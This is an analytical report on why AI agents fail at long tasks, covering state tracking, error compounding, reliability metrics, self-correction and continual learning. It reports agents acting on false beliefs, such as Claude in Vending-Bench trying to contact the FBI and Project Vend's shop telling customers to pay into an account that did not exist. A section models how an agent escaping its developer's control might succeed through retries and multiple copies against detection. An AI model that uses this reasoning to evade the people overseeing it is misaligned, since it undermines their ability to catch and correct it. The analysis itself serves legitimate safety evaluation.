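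The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do no more than six. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432, Grok 4 did 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120. These results date from September 2025.

The experiment shows that poor execution can look like poor planning, and that training models to reason can largely fix the execution problem on a simple task. It shows less about agents in real settings, which choose among many possible actions and can often undo a mistake. An agent with a command line could also write a program to add up the numbers. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on three more realistic agent benchmarks.

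The task also requires some memory, because the model has to keep a running total. Models did much better when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. They struggled when they had to do both while keeping the total correct, which is similar to the problem in longer, messier tasks.

### Losing track of the state

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a long task made of easy parts. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and collects the money. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but can save notes and search them later.

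Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $907 for o3-mini and $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model had runs that went off course.

Sonnet's shortest run shows how one false belief can lead to more mistakes. The model assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It then misremembered the rule for going bankrupt and declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

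Lack of memory doesn't explain these failures well. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when agents went wrong and when their 30,000-token context windows filled up. Sonnet wrote itself a long summary each day but never reread it. The facts were available, but the model acted on a mistaken idea of the current situation.

Project Vend ran this test in the real world. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with people doing the physical work. It failed to make a profit. Anthropic reported that Claude sold some goods below cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. A second phase used newer models, better record-keeping tools and stricter procedures, and by December 2025 Anthropic said that loss-making weeks had mostly ended. Since several things changed at once, the result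 doesn't show how much the record-keeping helped. By August 2025, agents were running seven real machines in several companies' offices, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

The simulation has also become harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. In a competitive version reported by Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because rival machines take each other's customers. A low balance also doesn't prove that an agent lost track, since it might have kept perfect records and set bad prices.

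Tests that sort errors by cause give clearer evidence. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) has agents analyse data over many turns, with later questions depending on earlier results. It distinguishes three kinds of error that arise in long tasks:

- In a memory error, the agent fails to recall or use something from earlier.
- In a state error, it selects, updates or restores the wrong version of its analysis.
- In a cascade, its current step is correct in itself but relies on a wrong result from before.

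Together these made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. Cascades were the most common, and memory errors were less frequent. The agents therefore struggled mainly to keep a correct version of the analysis and work from it, and less to find old information. Still, every cascade starts with some other mistake, possibly a bad plan or a simple coding error, so the count is better evidence of how failures spread than of where they begin.

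Models fail in a similar way on finance tasks. In the failures that *RiskReason* (2026) reviews, models often calculated a bank's initial exposure correctly but then failed to carry the updated balance forward, or applied a rule at the wrong stage. Some other failures were only mistakes in reporting the answer.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separates state from execution more directly. The model works through a series of steps and keeps a counter, which it writes down and reads back each time. Inserting blocks of extra text harmed the counter's accuracy far more than the model's work on each step. So a model can keep doing each step correctly while losing its place in the task, even when it has its place written down. The experiment tested only one kind of counter and particular blocks of text, and the result may not hold for the strongest models.

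### Long tasks that agents complete

Some agents can now rebuild a large program from scratch, which they couldn't do if they always lost track after a few hours. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests this by giving an agent a working program, its documentation and examples of its use, but not its source code. The agent has to write a new program that behaves in exactly the same way. The benchmark has 25 programs to copy, and about a third of the tests stay hidden until the end so that the agent can't just memorise the right outputs.

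Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a programmer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. In another task, an agent worked for 19 days without human help. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, but that every model failed the most complex tasks.

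The human times are estimates, and the models may have seen the original programs in training. However, agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they seemed to have memorised, so memorisation can't fully explain the results.

These tasks require all three abilities. The agent has to devise a structure for the whole program, keep thousands of lines consistent and write them with very few mistakes. But the setting makes each easier. The original program specifies precisely what to build, and a tool lets the agent test its work against the visible examples at any time. The code also records most of the state of the task. When the history gets too long for the model to process, the scaffold condenses it, and the agent can still read the files it has written. An agent running a vending business has no such safeguard if it forgets a delivery, and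 it may not discover the mistake for days.

### Which ability is the main limit now?

The evidence from 2026 most strongly suggests that models fail at long tasks because they track the state of the task poorly. Execution was a severe weakness in models that answered without reasoning, but by September 2025 GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,000 simple steps in a row. In LongDS-Bench, relatively few errors come from failing to recall earlier information. Agents more often work from a wrong version of the situation, and the mistake carries into every later step.

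This fits the results of *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), which divides long command-line tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 47% of the tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol 44%, while the weakest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, completed 17%. Sonnet passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and GLM 74%. Over six segments, that modest gap compounds to a nearly threefold difference in completion rate. Pass rates alone aren't enough to tell whether lost state, bad plans or careless steps caused the failures.

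Planning is the strongest rival explanation. *The Tasteful Agent* shows that current models choose badly when the consequences are far off, and that extra reasoning doesn't help. An agent with perfect records would still make those choices badly, so planning could become the main limit as soon as agents stop losing track. To tell whether planning or losing track matters more now, evaluators could give current agents a correct, constantly updated record of the task, as Sinha and colleagues did with corrected histories, and see how many failures disappear.

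Losing track offers little protection on tasks where the agent can quickly test whether each step worked, because attackers can add records and frequent checks to the scaffold. This weakness is likely to last longer where feedback is slow, because the agent can work from a false belief for weeks before finding evidence against it.

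## How far do errors, and the failure to correct them, limit what agents can do?

Even an agent that plans well and keeps accurate records makes mistakes, and a long task gives it many chances to make them. Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that this makes language models unreliable at anything long. In his argument, every token a model writes has some chance of taking the answer off course, and because the model builds on what it has already written, it can't get back. If each step goes wrong with probability e and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through n steps is

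(1 − e)ⁿ.

At 99% success per step, an agent gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is correct if every error is permanent. If the agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors in time, the chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With e still at 1%, repair greatly increases that chance.

| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
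|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Correcting 90% of errors helps as much as making 90% fewer. So LeCun's conclusion depends on how often models leave errors uncorrected, which only experiments can measure. In some settings the rate is already very low. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines. If its copy was as long as the original and averaged ten tokens a line, it contained about 160,000 tokens. To have even a 50% chance of writing that much without leaving a serious error uncorrected, the model would have to leave fewer than five such errors per million tokens.

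Errors may not be independent either. Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes in an agent's history can lead to more mistakes, but an agent may also make fewer as it comes to understand a task. Researchers have used METR's data to try to work out which of these happens.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

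S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is its 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, not far from the predicted 19. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them can end the attempt, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success rate would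 fall to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the formula much less well. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, the longest it had published by then. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar gap on the newer set. Given its 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formula predicts nearly four hours at 80%, but METR estimated a little over one.

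### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Ord had already suggested one explanation in a footnote. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and mixing them distorts the curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its 80% horizon is 22 minutes, because the hard tasks pull the average down. But its 50% horizon is about 170 minutes, because by then it fails nearly all the hard tasks and still completes nearly all the easy ones. The ratio is 0.13 instead of 0.322, even though the failure rate stays constant within each task.

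A second explanation is that agents really do fail less as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which medical researchers use for survival times:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

Here λ sets the time scale and κ sets how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones. For people, it was about 0.37. Larger models failed less overall, but their κ was no lower. Hamilton suggested that people correct their errors better than models do, but warned that the estimates rest on little data.

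Ord accepted this in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because its κ was close to other models'. A κ of 0.6 would put its 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, which is still too long, though closer to 27 minutes than 93 is.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) objects that such a curve cannot show what happens within a task. METR observes each task at only one length, so a falling curve could come from agents that improve as they go or from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The curve could fall even if the failure rate rose within every task.

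Repeated runs can help separate these possibilities. If some tasks are too hard for an agent, its runs on the same task will tend to end the same way. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long, where k is the equivalent of κ within a single task. With a constant failure rate, an agent should succeed twice on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. The matching task is longer than two hours if the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and shorter if the rate rises.

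Zhao found no evidence of falling failure rates in METR's data, which removes the main support for the claim that they fall. For the five strongest models on the older set of tasks, including Opus 4.5, the results suggested rising rates. On the newer set, that finding disappears if the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. The method also assumes that runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and neither assumption can be confirmed from the data. A rising k might also only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The analysis therefore doesn't establish that failure rates rise.

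Part of the gap may also come from how METR measures. The few failures on tasks under 15 minutes that raise Opus 4.6's 50% horizon also lower its 80% horizon. When METR counted them as successes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Errors in the listed times for how long tasks take humans have a similar effect, since a task listed at ten minutes may take an hour. METR roughly estimates that correcting for these errors would raise 80% horizons by about 20%.

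Chance may also explain some of the gap between the half-life formula's prediction and METR's result. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At the lower end, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the 27 minutes that METR reported.

Estimates of an agent's 80% horizon therefore vary widely. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. For what was probably Opus 4.5, this gave a horizon of about 110 minutes on a task of typical difficulty and about 5 minutes on a task picked at random. METR's figure on the newer set was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his version of the random-task calculation gave about twice METR's figures for recent models, perhaps because he left out tasks whose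 human times were only guesses.

Time horizons at higher success rates are even more uncertain. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, though the two fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

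A single success rate hides how an agent's failures are spread. If it succeeds on half of all runs, it may always solve half the tasks, or it may solve every task half the time. Researchers use two measures to tell these apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. For a task on which each independent try succeeds with probability p,

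pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

Evaluators don't know p, so they run each task m times, count the c successes and consider every way of choosing k of those runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k).

They then average over tasks. With six successes in eight runs, for example, pass@2 is 96% and pass^2 is 54%.

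The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. *Bank-World* (2026) gave versions of Gemini, Opus and Grok eight tries at each of 25 banking tasks.

| Model | Never solved | Solved sometimes | Solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 |
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Grok | 5 | 19 | 1 |

Opus had the fewest tasks that it solved at least once, but by far the most that it solved on every attempt. A bank, which needs consistent results, would prefer Opus, while someone who needed only one success would prefer Grok.

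Larger tests have similar results. On the 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Kimi K3 solved 94% at least once in 20 tries but only 18% all 20 times. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 87% and 22%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate on a single try, at 58%, but solved 47% of the tasks all 20 times, just behind Claude Opus 5.

In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 69% of single tries. Over eight tries per task, it solved 87% of tasks at least once and 44% all eight times. If every task had been equally hard, with a 69% chance of success on each try, it would have solved only 5% of them all eight times. Most of its failures therefore come from particular tasks that are hard for it rather than from random slips. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had nearly the same single-try rates, 29% and 28%, but Gemini solved 18% of the tasks every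 time and Kimi almost none.

Eight tries are too few to establish that a model can't do something. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, a model's true chance of success may lie between zero and one even if it fails every try or succeeds every time. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all eight tries 43% of the time, but an attacker who uses it a hundred times will almost certainly succeed. Pass@k also doesn't set a limit on what the model could do after further training.

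### When one mistake ends the attempt

How much unreliability protects people depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each try at a break-in succeeds with probability s, alerts the defender with probability d, and otherwise fails without anyone noticing. If the agent keeps trying until it either succeeds or sets off an alert, its overall chance of success is

s / (s + d).

Suppose a single try succeeds 10% of the time. If one try in a hundred sets off an alert, the agent will get in before setting one off 91% of the time. If one in ten does, it gets in half the time, and if every failure does, it gets in only 10% of the time. Halving the chance of an alert helps an attacker as much as doubling the chance of success. A defender who notices more failed tries can therefore make an unreliable agent much less dangerous without making any single try harder.

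Self-correction is also limited because some errors can't be undone. An agent can rewrite a faulty program, but it can't recall a message it sent to the wrong person. Suppose an agent makes an error at 1% of steps, can't undo one in five of those errors, and repairs nine in ten of the rest. It will finish 100 steps with no unrepaired errors 76% of the time, compared with 90% if all its errors could be undone and it still repaired nine in ten. Even if it repaired every error that could be undone, it would succeed only 82% of the time.

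Unreliability is weak protection against a criminal who uses agents to attack thousands of small firms, since an alert at one firm rarely stops the attacks on the others. It is much stronger protection against an agent that tries to escape its developer's control, since the developer can shut it down or retrain it after noticing one failed attempt. Running many copies doesn't remove the agent's risk of being caught. If each of a thousand copies has an independent 0.1% chance of being noticed, there is a 63% chance that at least one is.

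For threats where attackers can easily retry, evaluators should report pass@k with as many tries as an attacker could make. Where one mistake ends the attempt, pass^k is more suitable, but it also counts failures that wouldn't end the attempt. A better measure is the share of runs in which the agent makes no mistake a defender would notice.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where good average performance is not enough. The Princeton researchers divided reliability into four dimensions and tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out tasks with known faults.

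| Dimension | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Low in all models, and often no better in larger ones |
| Robustness | Reword instructions, change data formats and make tools fail | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still caused many failures |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | Confidence matched average success better in recent models, but on GAIA they got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
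| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules and rate the damage | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues combined the first three dimensions into one score and kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose a lot, but the combined score rose only a little. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability also rose less than their accuracy.

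The study's consistency measure may exaggerate the lag. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's score is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time gets 0. A model that improves from never solving a hard task to solving it on half its runs therefore gets a lower consistency score, although it has become more useful and more dangerous. This measure is reasonable for an airline deciding whether to trust an agent with refunds, but pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed, is more informative for judging harm because it rises with p. The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and 26 tasks is a small sample.

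When the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, using faults such as interface and login errors, most agents performed almost as well as before. Such faults are easy to notice, whereas the weak results on predictability involve mistakes with no error message, which an agent can correct only if it realises by itself that its finished work is wrong.

### Can models correct themselves?

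Early research found little evidence that language models could correct their own errors. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether the answers were right. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that the models could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that revising sometimes made their answers worse. Kamoi and colleagues then reviewed the wider literature and found no study in which a prompted model had corrected itself using its own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

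Revision can do harm because a model that can't tell good answers from bad ones will change both. If a share a of its answers are right, and a review repairs a share y of the wrong ones but spoils a share x of the right ones, accuracy rises only if

(1 − a)y > ax.

If a model that is right 80% of the time reviews its answers and corrects a quarter of the wrong ones, its accuracy rises by 5 points. Changing just over 6% of its right answers to wrong ones cancels that gain. At 95% accuracy, changing 1.3% is enough to cancel the gain from correcting a quarter of the errors. The more accurate a model is, the better it has to be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones for review to help. Asking a model to check an answer may itself cause it to spoil some right answers, because the request suggests that something is wrong.

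These findings applied to models that had learned mainly by imitating text, and most text doesn't show its author making and fixing mistakes. Reinforcement learning changed this by strengthening habits such as rechecking and redoing a step when they lead to correct answers. That may help explain why o1 got stuck on failed actions less often than GPT-4, and why reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors in Sinha and colleagues' adding task. Agents also get a lot of outside feedback, such as the error message when a program doesn't run. The 2023 results are therefore weak evidence of how well a current agent fixes broken code, and are more relevant to false assumptions that nothing in the agent's environment contradicts.

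*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured how often models fail to correct errors that they are able to correct. It placed the same error either in the user's text or in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then had to continue. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, which means roughly that the models missed almost two thirds of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's text.

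A planted error might be one the model would never make, so Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When he presented these to the same models as someone else's work, they caught some of them, so they had the knowledge to catch those errors the first time but hadn't used it.

When Tsui inserted a word such as "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, with no further training. By evaluators' standards, this failure is close to spurious, since anyone who controls the model's output can make the same change. Relying on the blind spot for safety would therefore be a mistake, even in the models that have it. The 64.5% figure also doesn't apply to the leading models of 2026, which have had extensive reasoning training.

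Another easy remedy, proposed in *Cross-Context Review*, is to have the model review its work in a new session that contains the finished product but not the conversation that led to it. The model then sees its own errors as if someone else had made them. The paper predicts that this will remove the cause of the blind spot but doesn't measure the blind spot directly. A new session also may not correct a false belief about how a network is set up, because a second copy of the model will probably believe the same thing. Only evidence from the network itself would correct either copy.

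### Planting known errors in an agent's work

An agent may fail to correct an error because it didn't notice anything wrong, blamed the wrong step, or found the right step but repaired it badly. Evaluators can distinguish these failures of detection, location and repair by planting an error, since they then know what it is and where it is.

Testers would start with a run that has gone well so far and change one fact in its history. For example, the agent's notes might say that a password belongs to machine 14 when it belongs to machine 41. The agent then continues from that point under one of four conditions. The success rates here are invented and assume 100 runs under each condition.

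| Condition | What the agent still has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | Only the rest of the task | 80% |
| Planted error, with its exact place pointed out | Repair | 72% |
| Planted error, with a warning that one exists | Locate and repair | 60% |
| Planted error, with no warning | Detect, locate and repair | 20% |

Dividing each rate by the one above it estimates how well the agent does each part. It repairs 90% of the errors that someone points out (72/80), locates 83% of those it knows exist (60/72) and detects only 33% by itself (20/60). Improving its debugging would hardly help, but a program that regularly prompted it to check its notes might.

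Besides revealing that an error exists, the warning may make the agent more careful in general. Evaluators can check this by giving the same warning when there is no error. This also shows how often the agent "repairs" correct work, which is what made revision harmful in the early studies.

Evaluators should plant mistakes that the same model made in earlier runs rather than invented ones, which may stand out because no agent would make them. Some errors should soon cause a visible failure and others should stay hidden for many steps. Some should be in the agent's own notes and others in a file from a colleague. If the agent catches the colleague's errors but not its own, it has the blind spot Tsui describes, and a fresh session may be enough to fix it. If it misses both, it probably lacks the knowledge to recognize the errors or never checks for them.

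Evaluators can also vary how much of the task remains after the error. Zhao recommends running agents repeatedly on the same task, cutting it off at several lengths and planting errors in some runs. Unlike METR's curves, this would show whether agents fail more or less often as a task goes on, whether one mistake leads to others, and how often agents recover.

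## Can models learn from experience and cope with unfamiliar settings?

An agent that corrects a mistake today may repeat it next week, because the correction didn't change the model. Continual learning is the ability to use experience from earlier tasks to do later ones better after deployment. It differs from remembering facts within one task. An agent searching a network may remember on Friday which machines it searched on Monday, but it has learned from experience only if it also searches the next network better.

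*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes this kind of learning with a formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the agent keeps outside them (such as notes or saved programs), e is its latest experience, and U is the procedure that updates both θ and s. If the weights stay frozen after release, everything the agent learns has to go into s. The lack of continual learning may therefore be a fundamental weakness, since a bigger training run before release still leaves the weights fixed afterwards. How much this limits an agent depends on how well s can substitute for θ.

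### Patel's argument and the replies

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that models lack continual learning more than they lack raw ability. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to do routine work for his show, such as cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the results five out of ten. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and learning what his audience liked. The models picked up some of his preferences during a session but lost them when it ended.

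Patel compared writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one a page of written instructions. No student would learn to play that way. He also doubted that summaries of past sessions would be enough. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement it had made with him because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel thought there was a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

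Ryan Greenblatt, first author on the study of password-locked models, replied that the difference is one of degree. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning also does. In his view, models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but both abilities were improving. He added that a different weakness limited models on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, agents did worse than software engineers who had three hours, mainly because the agents got confused or were bad at acting as agents.

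Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, gave an even chance of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research. In his forecast, developers start crudely, by fine-tuning a model on data from its work every week and later every day. Patel expected gradual progress too. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

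Patel's evidence is one person's experience of using early-2025 models for work that depends on taste. His comparison is strongest for skills that nobody can put into words. He accepts that software engineering is an exception because so much of it is text. Breaking into computers is an exception for the same reason, since an agent can write down the commands that worked.

### How well notes and long inputs substitute

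Reynolds pointed out that long inputs, written notes and retrieval may make up for frozen weights. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these methods help. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that learns these conventions needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

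They ran each system once with its accumulated history and once with a fresh start on every question, then calculated

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input, had a gain of 25.4% across six kinds of task. The results for GPT-5.4 show how much the storage method matters.

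| What GPT-5.4 kept | Gain |
|---|---|
| Its full history | 20.1% |
| Facts that software extracted and retrieved (Mem0) | 20.2% |
| A playbook, updated after each question (ACE) | 8.6% |
| Notes it wrote for itself | 7.8% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that giving an agent its plain history works better than using a dedicated memory system, though Mem0 matched plain history on gain. Agents often kept an early false belief even after feedback contradicted it. A better memory system would not fix that, and neither would updating the model's weights if the agent trained on the false belief. The benchmark has no human scores, so a gain of 25% doesn't show how far models are behind people.

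Experience may also make an agent faster without making it better. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on sequences of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. It compared agents that kept their session and files from earlier problems with agents that started afresh. A quarter of the way into the allotted time, the agents with experience led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with much better solutions when it had experience, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse.

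Most of the early lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner. Once the agents had one, experience didn't help them improve it any faster. However, the sequences had only three to five problems, and the advantage tended to grow over the course of the artificial ones. A head start could still matter in an attack if defenders respond within minutes.

Longer and more realistic jobs remain difficult. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. These scores don't separate learning from ordinary skill. An agent that never improved, but had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached, would score about the same, clearing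 about 46% of the levels and finishing about 24% of the tasks.

### Letting the weights change

A more direct remedy is to update the weights during use. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, developed a method called SEAL, which AISI names as a possible early sign of progress on continual learning. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in this case is a list of statements that follow from the passage.
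2. Software fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, which changes its weights.
3. The changed model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. During an earlier training phase, the researchers try several self-edits for each passage and reinforce the ones that lead to the best answers. The model thereby learns to write better study material for itself.

Before the update, a model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning it on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%, while SEAL raised it to 47.0%. But the same model can use these passages well when they are in its prompt, so a file of notes is still a better way to store simple facts, as long as it fits in the input.

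The best-known problem with changing weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, the model gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier passages. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that rejects or scales down harmful edits. SEAL is also slow to train, since testing each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. Every passage also needs a set of questions with known answers, which real work rarely provides.

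Results from 2026 suggest that how much a model forgets depends on the kind of update. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found little forgetting when researchers kept training a model on newer web data, which overlaps with what the model had already seen. An agent's experience of one job is much narrower than this web data. *Thomson* (2026) reports that large models tend to lose specific abilities slowly rather than collapse, which makes the damage hard to detect.

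*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained small models on twenty facts in sequence and found that they could recite a new fact more easily than they could apply it. Training on varied statements of the fact helped. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that research on updating weights during use is growing fast. Some of the methods it describes include a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into the weights. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any methods that update the weights, so their benchmark can't show whether these work better than keeping notes.

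### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

An agent may also need to learn within minutes when it meets something unlike anything in its training. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to isolate this ability. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019 and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. A harder version followed in 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, suspects that recent models were trained on similar puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours although its prompt didn't mention it.

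*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, a set of games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

If a good human player finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model scores

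(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the person scores only 1%, so a low score can mean either failure or wasteful success. The foundation says that people can solve every game, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

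When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. Both September scores came from the same private games and appeared in the same announcement.

### How much of the weakness was in the software?

OpenAI had found a likely explanation in July, when it examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It could still see its past moves and short notes, but the harness deleted the oldest ones when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it (compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

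The second harness in September, the Provider Adapter, makes the same two changes. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but changing the harness still adds 36 points at maximum effort. Much of Astra's apparent inability to master a new environment was therefore a spurious failure. Astra could work out the rules, but the standard harness made it hard to retain what it had learned.

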